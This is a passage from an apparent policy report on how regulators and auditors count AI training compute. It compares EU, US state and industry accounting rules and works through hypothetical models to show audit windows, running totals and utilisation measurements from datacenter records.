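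For the EU, the question is largely settled. The study acknowledges that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission follows the recital. For phi-4, a model known for the large share of synthetic text in its training data, generating that text took about 25% as much computation as pre-training, according to Epoch AI, so the European count would be about a quarter higher than the study's. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. It is also hard to audit, because a separate and stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, generated the text. When an outside company does such work on its own chips, an auditor at the developer's datacenter wouldn't find it in the site's records.

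The two documents also differ on how to count existing models that a developer uses as the starting point for a larger one. For example, a developer might combine ten models into a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text. If each of the ten took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission's rule gives 10^26 FLOP before any further training. The study counts only the largest component, which gives 10^25. When a developer merges models, both documents add up their training compute, and the study specifies that any base model the merged models share counts only once.

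Erben and colleagues argue that combining models this way mainly uses abilities the models already have, so adding up their training compute would overstate the result's capabilities. They admit that a developer could hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, although they know of no evidence that this is common. Their rule is also hard to apply consistently. If a developer trains separate models for text, images and sound and then fuses them, Erben and colleagues do add up all the training compute, and whether a developer is fusing models or starting from them may depend on how it describes its work. The sum is the safer rule for an auditor because the developer can't reduce it by describing the work differently.

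### The industry brief and its critics

Like the European list, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, leaves out recomputation because those operations replace results that the developer could have stored. It also leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model, on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include any information from them.

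Under the companies' proposal, if a developer combines several independently trained models and trains the result further, all the computation counts towards one model. A chatbot and a separate safety filter that have never trained together remain two models, each with its own total. The Frontier Model Forum would also allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, a much stricter limit than the study's 20%. If several variants of one base model exceed a limit, the developer would have to report only the best one every six months.

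Casper and colleagues object to several of these rules. They argue that developers could leave out large parts of their work by classifying it as something that doesn't count, and they propose seven principles of their own:

1. Count all the computation and technical costs of developing a model.
2. Leave out what others spent on resources that are open and free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
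4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical to obtain.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate limits for cost and for computation.
7. Update the limits and the accounting rules regularly.

The first principle includes teachers, discarded branches and even recomputation, each of which the Forum or the Commission would leave out. The sixth is partly a response to synthetic data. Generating text by machine takes a lot of computation but costs much less than having people write it, which takes none. A developer can therefore stay below a limit on either computation or spending by switching between the two sources, which is harder when both limits apply.

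The third principle is the weakest from an auditor's point of view. Casper and colleagues don't want to discourage safety work, so they would exempt activities such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against judging a technique by its purpose, because safety training may also make a model more capable. The Commission has no such exemption for training, and refusal training updates the model's parameters, so it counts. Counting it probably discourages little safety work, since a round of preference tuning in the Tülu example used a tiny fraction of the total compute.

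### Changes to a finished model

In the EU, a developer's own later training counts towards the same model. Another company that modifies the model usually has no duties as a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

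California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The law's duties fall on developers that used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations doesn't take on those duties.

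The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or failed experiments. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, handled later changes differently. According to Casper and colleagues, it had a second threshold for further work on a model it already covered. This approach may appeal to regulators because a modest amount of further training can substantially change a highly capable model.

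New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a separate rule for distillation. The Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations it took. Lawmakers later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so a compute claim made in New York should quote the text in force, as should one made in Illinois.

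### One model under four rules

Model Q is hypothetical. Its developer combined two of its own earlier models, Q1 and Q2, which did not share a base model, into a larger mixture of experts. The developer then trained the combined model further and applied reinforcement learning. It generated part of the training text with its own teacher model and never published that text. The table shows the computation for each activity and how much counts toward the total under each rule, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

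| Activity | Amount | EU | Study | California, read narrowly | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Q1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Training Q2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Training the combined model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, including all attempts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generating the synthetic text | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
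| Training the teacher | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Experiments and discarded branches | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Training the reward model | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26.5** | **11.0** | **7.5** | **9.5** | **26.3** |

The choice of rule matters at the American limit of 10^26 but not at the European limit of 10^25, which all four totals far exceed. The European rule puts Q at 1.1 × 10^26, compared with the study's total of 7.5 × 10^25. The difference of 3.5 × 10^25 comes from the synthetic text (1.5 × 10^25) and from Q2 (2.0 × 10^25), which the study leaves out because Q1 is larger. If the developer had merged Q1 and Q2 instead of building a larger model from them, the study would have counted both, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25.

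The wording of California's law doesn't settle whether Q is above the limit. Generating the text wasn't part of a training run or a modification of an earlier model, so a narrow reading excludes it and puts Q at 9.5 × 10^25, below the limit. But the law lists only what the total must include and doesn't describe that list as complete. A regulator could argue that the text was an essential part of the training, which would put Q at 1.1 × 10^26, above the limit.

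The earlier target counts for a 30% margin lead to similar results. The study's total is just below 7.7 × 10^25, so the model is cleared. The total under Casper and colleagues' principles is above 1.43 × 10^26, so the model is over the limit. The other two totals fall between these two counts, so the result is undecided. Better measurement wouldn't remove these differences, since all four totals come from the same records.

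### The case for counting teachers and experiments

The European total for Q leaves out 15.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than it includes. Critics of compute limits say the main weakness of such limits is that a developer can keep making its models more capable with computation that no rule counts. Epoch AI and its co-writers cite DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much computation to train. They add that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one and that distillation is becoming standard practice among leading developers. Some of these writers work for a company that such limits would affect, but Casper and colleagues, who want stricter accounting, make the same point. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the teacher.

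Erben and colleagues reply that nobody can attribute this computation to a particular model. Even with full access to a teacher's records, it would be extremely difficult to work out how much of its training improved the data it produced for the student. Even if someone could measure the improvement in the student, they would have no reliable way to convert it into a number of operations. One example they give is UltraFeedback, a public dataset for preference tuning. Its makers used 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers had not disclosed how much computation they took.

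This reply is only partly convincing. An auditor needs only a fixed convention for counting the teacher's FLOP, not a measure of how much the teacher contributed to a student's abilities. But the obvious conventions work badly. Suppose the teacher in the example, which took 12 × 10^25 FLOP to train, has five students. If each student's total includes all of the teacher's training, the five totals together include 60 × 10^25 FLOP of teacher training, although only 12 × 10^25 took place. Every student, however small, would also exceed the American limit. If the teacher's FLOP are instead divided equally among the students, each gets 2.4 × 10^25, but the developer could reduce that to 1.2 × 10^25 by training five more students it doesn't need.

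Counting compute by model family would avoid both problems, because the teacher's compute would appear only once, in the family's total. Casper and colleagues mention that regulation could apply to families or developers. But counting by family would require different laws, because current limits apply to individual models. It would also make every small student part of a very large total, even if the student is no more dangerous than an ordinary small model.

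Leaving a teacher's compute out of the student's total matters less if the law covers the teacher itself. If the developer sells access to it in Europe, a teacher of 12 × 10^25 FLOP is already subject to the heavier duties, and regulators know that the developer has the means to produce capable students. It is less clear whether the law covers a teacher that stays inside the company. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the Commission's FAQ treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A teacher used only to produce commercial students might meet that description, though the FAQ doesn't address the case.

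The attribution argument is stronger for experiments. A developer that learns from a failed run can apply the lesson to every later model, and so can its competitors if it publishes the result. Attributing all of the run's compute to the next model would therefore be arbitrary. It also seems odd for a developer's total to rise because some of its experiments happened to fail.

If a developer trains ten complete versions of a model at 10^25 FLOP each and releases the one that performs best, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues would count only one run, or 10^25 FLOP, because they treat the other nine as discarded branches. Yet in its data example, the Commission counted all 100 samples because the developer needed all of them to select the best 10. By the same logic, all ten runs should count, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. The Commission exempts experiments that help only through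 lessons learnt by people, but it's doubtful that selecting the best run fits that description. A claim should therefore include how many full-size versions the developer trained and what it did with the ones it didn't release.

The critics are right that a European total can leave out much of the computation behind a model's abilities. Adding the missing parts to the total fairly would be hard, but reporting them separately would be easier. Casper and colleagues want developers to itemise their accounts and justify each exemption. Q's developer could do this with four extra lines below its total: 12.0 for the teacher, 3.0 for experiments, 0.3 for the reward model and 0.2 for tests. A regulator that saw the teacher's figure would have reason to look closely at Q even if its official total were below the limit. A developer that bought its synthetic text from another company couldn't give a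 precise FLOP figure, but it could report how many tokens it bought and what it paid, and estimate the computation from the market price, as Casper and colleagues suggest.

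## Setting the start, end and length of the window

An auditor adds up only the relevant computation done during the audit window. If windows are short and each count starts from zero, a model's total training compute can exceed a legal limit without any audit detecting it, even if the operator reports every figure correctly. The minimum window length needed to prevent this depends on how fast the site computes.

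### The time a site needs to reach a limit

A site that puts all its chips on one model reaches a limit after this many seconds:

t = L / (N × H × U)

L is the limit in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. The invented site has 16,384 chips with a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they perform 6.48 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so they need 1.54 × 10^7 seconds, or about 179 days, to reach 10^26. (The 71 days given earlier for a site of this size assumed that the chips always ran at their peak rate.)

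| H100 chips at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 71 days | 714 days |
| 16,384 | 18 days | 179 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The same formula gives the number of chips needed to reach a limit in a given time. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 32,500 chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, where the formula gives about 38,000. The paper's figure would fit a peak rate of about 630 trillion FLOP/s per chip, so it may be based on a slower chip. An auditor who used 60,000 as a rule of thumb would wrongly dismiss a site with 45,000 chips, so it is better to calculate the number for the chips actually installed.

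### Three windows that each look safe

Model M uses 24.00 million of the invented site's 35.39 million chip-hours in a 90-day window. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 3.42 × 10^25 FLOP (calculated in the next section), which is 34% of the American limit. Suppose M starts from scratch on the first day and trains at the same pace for three windows in a row.

| Window | Opening balance | Added in the window | Closing balance |
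|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–90 | 0 | 3.42 × 10^25 | 3.42 × 10^25 |
| Days 91–180 | 3.42 × 10^25 | 3.42 × 10^25 | 6.84 × 10^25 |
| Days 181–270 | 6.84 × 10^25 | 3.42 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

M passes 10^26 FLOP on day 264. An auditor who looked only at the "added" column would find a third of the limit and clear the model at each of the three checks.

Auditing each window more carefully wouldn't help. Even if M had every chip at the site, 90 days at 40% utilisation would add only 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so no single window there could contain 10^26. M does pass the European limit of 10^25 on day 27, well inside the first window. Resetting the count to zero for each window does the most harm when the limit is large compared with the compute the site can supply in one window.

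### Four kinds of window

| Window | What starts it | What closes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The life of one model | The first computation that counts towards the model or its ancestors | The model's withdrawal, or a cut-off date for an interim count | Nothing in principle, but old records may be lost or belong to another company |
| A fixed calendar period | A set date, such as 1 January | A set date, such as 31 March | All work on the model before and after |
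| A rolling period | A point a set number of days ago | The present day | Slow runs, and work done before a long pause |
| A period with an opening balance | A set date, plus the FLOP already spent on the model | A set date, when the total becomes the next opening balance | Whatever the opening balance left out |

The limits refer to the life of the model, but an auditor should open the window at the earliest computation that counts, even if it comes before the model's lifecycle begins. The European Commission dates the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, which may follow smaller experimental runs, but some of the computation it counts towards 10^25 takes place earlier. For example, if a developer generates private synthetic text in January and starts pre-training on it in March, the January work belongs in the total.

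The lifecycle doesn't end while the model remains in use. The European Commission tells developers to monitor the cumulative total throughout the lifecycle, so a developer that stopped counting at release would be taking a risk, even though Recital 111 of the AI Act mentions activities "prior to deployment", which might suggest that counting stops there. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model without separate runs. An auditor would then have to choose dates for interim totals.

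Calendar periods are convenient because they match bills and company accounts, but a developer can stay under the limit in each period by splitting a model's training across two of them. Longer periods don't prevent this. With one-year periods and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could use 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP on a model by 31 December and the same amount again from 1 January. Each year's total would be under the limit, although the model would have taken 1.98 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

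A rolling period has no fixed boundary to plan around, because the auditor recalculates the total every day over a set period, such as the last 365 days. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a similar trigger for chip purchases, which would apply to any customer that buys more than a set number within 12 months. For training, a rolling limit of 10^26 FLOP in 365 days amounts to an average limit of 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP per day. M trains at 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP per day and would exceed the limit. A model trained at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP per day would never exceed it, even though its total would pass 10^26 FLOP after 400 days.

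### A running total for each model

When a limit applies to total training compute, an auditor should keep a running total for each model instead of resetting the count with each window. The windows can stay short, provided that each one starts from the previous window's closing total. Totals kept by site would not be enough, because a model can move to another site and the first site's accounts would not cover the training done there.

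In practice, the developer would attach a short record to each checkpoint that it keeps or hands over. The record should give:

- a digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the parameters
- the fingerprints of the checkpoints it came from
- the FLOP spent so far, with the error margin and the counting rule
- the cut-off time, and the name of whoever verified the balance

Any error in the opening balance carries forward into the total. Model A, from the first example, arrived at the site with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of earlier training. If that figure is accurate to within 30% and the site's own 3 × 10^25 FLOP to within 10%, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 could be wrong by 2.7 × 10^25, or about 25%. Measuring the site's compute perfectly would reduce that only to 22%, so with a model like A, an auditor learns more by checking the records of earlier training.

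Adding windows together reduces the percentage error in the total if the windows' errors are independent. For example, if each of M's three windows has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15%, the total has a standard deviation of about 9% because the errors partly cancel. If the operator assumed the same wrong utilisation in all three, the total is off by the same percentage as each window. The record should therefore keep the chip-hours and utilisation behind each balance, so that an auditor who later finds a better utilisation figure can correct every window.

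A running total doesn't settle every case. With a 30% margin, M is clearly below the American limit until its estimate reaches 7.7 × 10^25, on day 203. It is clearly above the limit only once the estimate reaches 1.43 × 10^26, which would happen on day 377. The closing balance of 1.03 × 10^26 falls between these two figures, so M needs a second, more exact count, which is still far better than clearing it a third time.

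The auditor may also need the date on which M passed the limit. According to the European Commission, the heavier duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition, and contesting them doesn't suspend them. The auditor couldn't tell from a closing total on day 90 that M had passed 10^25 on day 27, so operators should keep daily or weekly subtotals.

### Runs that stop and restart

Pausing a run does not change its cumulative compute. If M stopped on day 100 and resumed eight months later, its opening balance would be the FLOP it had accumulated by day 100. In practice, the two parts are hard to recognise as one run, because "run" often means something different in the logs.

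Training software commonly starts a new log entry when a job restarts after a fault. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 GPUs (chips such as the H100), reports 24 logged runs and 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours, or one termination every 56 hours. At M's pace, 56 hours of training uses about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the American limit. A claim that counted each log entry as a separate run would put each one far below every limit discussed here except the European limit of 10^23 FLOP.

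The study's records also differ on how often training failed, because the training software and the hardware monitors count different things. The software logged 23 abnormal terminations, while the monitors recorded 17 failure events. An auditor should join log entries by the checkpoint each one loaded, since neither names nor fault counts are a reliable way to join them.

A restart also repeats some work, because a crashed run goes back to its last checkpoint and loses everything since. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints more often, uses Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a crash loses 15 minutes on average, or 4,096 chip-hours on about 16,000 chips. At that rate, the 419 failures Meta reported would have led to 1.7 million chip-hours of repeated work, or about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The actual loss may have been smaller. Erben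 and colleagues cite an estimate that failures lowered utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

The Commission doesn't say in its list whether the lost work counts. The lost updates never reached the final model, which is a reason to leave them out, but they were part of the pre-training run and the chip-hours already include them. For an "at most" claim, it is simplest to keep the lost work in the total and show it on a separate line.

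### Later training and borrowed weights

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it a year later with another 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^26, just over a limit of 10^26. An audit of the second year alone would count only the fine-tuning, which is 6% of the limit. European and Californian rules both add a developer's own later training to the total, so the developer has to keep a record of the first year's compute for as long as it might train the model again.

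A developer that starts from another developer's parameters may not know how much compute went into training them. The European Commission's one-third test, which decides whether a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, has a fallback for this case. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute compares the compute used for its modification with a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The threshold determines who has a provider's duties, but it doesn't estimate the original's compute, so it can't serve as the window's opening balance. For an "at most" claim, the second developer would still need an upper estimate of that compute, perhaps from the original's size and training data.

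Small modifications can also add up. Suppose training the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and three companies then add 1.9 × 10^24 each, one after another. Each addition is just under a third of the original, so none of the companies becomes a provider under the Commission's test. But the final model has taken 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit for systemic risk. If each company passed on the running total with the checkpoint, at least the last one would know this. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice once it is reasonably certain that the original training and later work together will exceed the limit. The Commission's test does not require this of a company that adds less than a third.

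### Several sites or cloud accounts

When two sites train the same model, each should report only the compute it added, and the developer should add both amounts to a single running total. Suppose both sites start from a checkpoint that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and each adds 3 × 10^25. If the developer merges the results, the merged model's total is 10 × 10^25 FLOP, because the shared checkpoint counts once. Adding the two sites' final totals would count the checkpoint twice and give 14 × 10^25. If the developer keeps the results separate, there are two models of 7 × 10^25 FLOP each, both below the American limit.

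A cloud provider can fairly easily detect a training run spread over its own datacenters, because it has the records for all of them. Heim and colleagues consider detection much harder when a customer uses several providers, and they want providers to exchange information in a way that protects customers' secrets. Avellar and Grunewald make a similar proposal, modelled on how banks share signs of fraud.

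Heim and colleagues also argue that the limit deters this kind of splitting. Each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the limit is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep its share at each one below the limit. This is true for a model far above the limit, but a developer could train a model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP with only two providers, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP at each. Auditors most need an exact total for models this close to the limit.

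### Using speed as an early warning

With a running total, the auditor can see when a model has passed the limit and, given the training speed, get some warning beforehand. The days remaining are the FLOP left before the limit divided by the FLOP used per day. At its current pace, M has 173 days left at the end of its first window and 83 at the end of its second. Since the next audit is 90 days away, the auditor knows on day 180 that M will pass 10^26 FLOP before that audit unless the developer slows or stops training.

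A customer's computing speed can also expose a training run that moves from one provider to the next. Suppose a developer rents 16,384 H100s for 45 days at each of four providers in turn. At 40% utilisation it uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at each, a quarter of the American limit of 10^26, and 1.01 × 10^26 in all. Each provider's total is well below the limit, but each can see that the customer is working fast enough to reach it in 179 days, and can ask where the model came from. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both the speed and the total. If the developer used all four providers at the same time, with a quarter of the chips at each, the speed at any one of them would look modest too, and only shared records would reveal the whole run.

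Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers that use more than a certain number of chip-hours in a quarter, but they don't specify the number. One way to set it is with the time-to-limit formula. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so a threshold of 17.6 million per quarter would catch any customer on course to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, including the developer of M. It would miss a customer that arrives with a checkpoint already trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, because that customer needs only 14 million more chip-hours. To catch such customers, the provider also needs to ask for the opening balance.

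Speed thresholds for whole clusters have a similar weakness. The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just above that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The invented site has a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about a sixth of the threshold, but it could train a model past 10^26 FLOP in half a year.

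A high computing speed should lead to questions and perhaps an earlier audit, but auditors still need the total training compute to find that the model is over the limit. A customer may use thousands of chips for only three days, or use them to answer users' questions instead of training.

### Notification deadlines and reporting periods

Existing and proposed schemes use very different intervals, partly because they report different things.

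| Scheme | Interval | What it reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of meeting the limit, or of knowing that the model will | The estimate for one model | In force |
| US rules for validated data centers | Twice a year | Chip inventories | In force |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Twice a year | Total FLOP for each cloud customer | Proposal |
| Dean and Larsen | Every two weeks | Shares of a company's compute by use | Proposal |

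The EU's two-week notification deadline can start running long before the model reaches 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run, because they plan the run and reserve the chips in advance. If M's developer planned a 270-day run, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of that estimate, without waiting for day 27. The early start matters more at larger sites, because a developer with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could use another 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the two weeks after passing the limit.

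Forecasts become more reliable as the run approaches. Erben and colleagues say a developer could notify regulators as early as infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months ahead, but its estimate would be very uncertain. They prefer notification when the developer commits its chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then the developer has finished its trial runs and can give a confident figure, although regulators have little time to prepare. For continuous training, they suggest notification when the developer commits to a programme that it expects to pass the limit within a set period.

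Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training runs typically take two to six months. A two-month run that starts on a random day has a one-in-three chance of crossing a boundary between half-years, and a two-in-three chance of crossing one between 90-day windows. A six-month run almost always crosses a half-year boundary and always crosses at least one 90-day boundary. Opening balances are therefore necessary for ordinary runs as well as slow ones like M's.

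Twice-yearly reports are also slow. A customer with 100,000 H100s could start a run in January, pass 10^26 FLOP in February and release the model in spring, before its cloud provider sends the first report in July. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the provider would add up the compute used by all of each customer's jobs. That total is an upper bound on the compute that went into any one of the customer's models at that provider during the half-year, so it can rule out a large run there. But it doesn't show which model the compute went into or how much that model had already received. Their paper is about enforcing export controls, for which a total per customer may be enough. As of July 2026, those controls didn't directly regulate cloud access.

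Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies could publish a breakdown of their compute every two weeks. A two-to-six-month run would then appear in roughly 4 to 13 reports. M would add 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP between reports and would pass the American limit during the 19th two-week period. But the reports would give the share of a company's compute that goes into improving its models, with no total for any one model. The proposal is meant to check whether companies are slowing down, and restarting the count every two weeks doesn't interfere with that. To check a limit on training compute, the company would also have to report each large model's running total, which it could calculate from the same job log.

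A suitable interval depends on the size of the site. One option is to close the balance at least four times in the time the site would need to reach the limit. For a limit of 10^26, that would mean every 45 days at the invented site and about once a week at a site with 100,000 H100s. Sites that can't train large models could report much less often.

### How long to keep the records

The retention periods in this table assume that an audit and any dispute about it end within 180 days after a window closes, and that M stays in use for three years after its 270 days of training.

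| Window | How long to keep detailed logs | Age of the oldest log at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period of 90 days | Until 180 days after the window closes | 270 days |
| Rolling period of 365 days | Until 545 days after each day's work | 545 days |
| Life of the model | Until 180 days after the withdrawal of the model and everything built from it | More than four years |
| Opening balance carried forward | Until 180 days after each closing, with the verified balance kept for the model's life | 270 days for logs, more than four years for the balance |

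A verified opening balance takes up almost no space, whereas detailed logs from thousands of chips are bulky. Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, which makes individual chip logs unwieldy to submit. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time.

However, deleting the detailed logs after 180 days would be risky. If evidence of false reporting appears two years later, an auditor can't recheck a balance from averages that the operator calculated. The counting rules may also change, and an auditor can't tell from a single verified total how much of the compute went to synthetic data or reinforcement learning. A reasonable compromise is to keep the detailed logs for several years and the verified balance, broken down by activity, for as long as the model or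 any descendant is in use. The five-year retention period promised in the rewritten claim would cover M in this example, but not a model that someone built from M in 2032.

Existing law requires only some of the records needed to audit a past window. The European Commission expects developers to keep a model's technical documentation, including the compute used, up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, but a summary can satisfy that duty without the underlying job logs. Avellar and Grunewald point out that general US record-keeping rules for exports don't cover inventory logs, although validated data centers must keep them. Without an inventory from a past window, an auditor can't confirm how many chips a site had then.

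Opening balances will be hardest to check for older models. Developers that released a model in Europe before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, and may have trained it before anyone asked them to keep compute records. If such a developer continues training from an old checkpoint, it may have to estimate the opening balance with a wide margin, and it should label that estimate as unverified.

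## Calculating FLOP from datacenter records

For each audit window, the auditor needs the number of FLOP that the site added to a model. Datacenters don't usually record that figure. They do record chips, hours and how hard the chips worked, and the auditor can calculate the FLOP from these:

C = N × L × H × U

N, H and U are the number of chips, the peak rate and the utilisation, as in the time-to-limit formula. C is the training compute, and L is now the time the chips ran, in seconds. The European Commission calls this the hardware-based approach. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on it, because it works for any training technique and lets the operator keep the model's design secret. Its drawback is that it gives one total for everything the chips did in the hours counted. If a law excludes some activity, the auditor can subtract it only if the operator ran it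 as a separate job.

### The record behind each term

| Term | Record | What the record measures |
|---|---|---|
| N, chips | Inventory | Chips installed, including broken and idle ones |
| L, seconds | Job-scheduler log | How long each job held its chips, including time spent starting up or waiting |
| H, peak rate | Datasheet, plus the training configuration | The highest possible speed in one number format |
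| U, utilisation | Chip telemetry, or the training software's throughput log | Several different things, only some of which are arithmetic |

An inventory gives only an upper bound on N. An inspector can check the inventory by comparing the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the operator's rack-by-rack equipment lists, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. Export filings are a weaker substitute because they show how many chips a buyer has received, and some of those chips may have since left the building.

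A job scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs. Its log records N and L together as chip-hours, which helps because the number of chips in a run changes whenever machines fail. At the invented site, M used 24.00 million chip-hours over 2,160 hours, an average of 11,111 chips. The log counts chip-hours from when a job receives its chips, so it includes time spent loading data, restoring a checkpoint or waiting for a broken machine, when the chips do little arithmetic.

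The datasheet figure for H is a calculated maximum. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it for the H100. The chip has 132 processors, each of which can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, and its clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second for this kind of work. Multiplying the three gives 989 trillion FLOP/s. Under heavy load, the chip slows its clock to limit heat and power. When the researchers, who work at Nvidia, had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, its clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, 74% of the maximum. At that clock speed, the most the chip could achieve was about 730 trillion FLOP/s.

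### Readings that go by the name of utilisation

The best-known reading is the "GPU utilisation" shown by Nvidia's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi. *AIMeter* (2025), a paper on measuring AI's energy use, defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the chip's processors. A chip counts as fully busy even if the program uses a small part of it or spends most of its time fetching data from memory. In one of the paper's sample reports, a chip averages 64% on this reading, but its processors hold on average only 20% of the work they have room for. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) likewise classes the reading as a measure of activity over time, not efficiency.

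If M's chips were busy 95% of the time, an auditor who used the busy reading as U would calculate 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.42 × 10^25. Overstating the total can't hide a breach, but it would stop the auditor from clearing M against the American limit at a 30% margin.

A related reading, SM utilisation, gives the share of time in which the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), its processors, were busy. It is more informative than the busy reading but still measures time. According to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), Nvidia added continuous sampling of such readings to its management library starting with the H100 generation, so an operator with older chips may have kept only the busy reading.

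Pedersen and colleagues propose a reading that does measure arithmetic. AI chips do nearly all their training work in circuits built for multiplying matrices, and a counter on the chip records the share of clock cycles in which those circuits are active. Multiplying that share by the ratio of the chip's actual clock speed to its maximum gives the fraction of its peak rate at which the chip is working. If the circuits are active in 50% of cycles and the clock averages 80% of its maximum, the chip is working at 40% of its peak rate. The method misses other arithmetic, but matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model. The operator doesn't need to change its training software, and one sample every 30 seconds is enough. In a 50-minute test, sampling at that interval shifted the result by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

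The training software usually provides a second way to estimate utilisation. It logs how much text the model processes per second, multiplies that by the number of operations each piece of text requires, and divides by the peak rate. This works only if the number of operations is right. Pedersen and colleagues compared the software's readings with the chips' counters on 608 training jobs at one H100 cluster in 2025. The average was 25.1% from the software and 25.0% from the chips, but the two readings for a single job differed by 6 percentage points on average. In the worst group, the software reported 54% utilisation for a job on 288 chips where the counters showed 26%. The model compressed its data before passing them to its expert subnetworks, and the software's calculation had ignored the compression. After the correction, the software's figure fell to 18%.

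The operator of that job would have overstated its training compute threefold in good faith. Reported figures can also be too low. For a video model in the same study, the reported figure was 26%, while the counters showed 34%. The two figures agreed more closely on large jobs, which are the ones an auditor cares about. In every group of jobs with 768 chips or more, the average difference was below 5 percentage points.

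### The invented run and the site's ceiling

M's operator reports a utilisation of 40%, so the calculation for the window is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 24.00 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds | 8.64 × 10^10 chip-seconds |
| × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 8.54 × 10^25 FLOP at the peak rate |
| × 0.40 | **3.42 × 10^25 FLOP** |

If M started from scratch in this window and trained in 16-bit numbers, the chip-hours in the middle row could not have produced 10^26 FLOP, the American limit, at any utilisation. The auditor can therefore clear M against that limit without knowing U. But M would pass the European limit of 10^25 FLOP at any utilisation above 12%.

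The same calculation for every chip-hour at the site gives the site's ceiling:

35.39 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP

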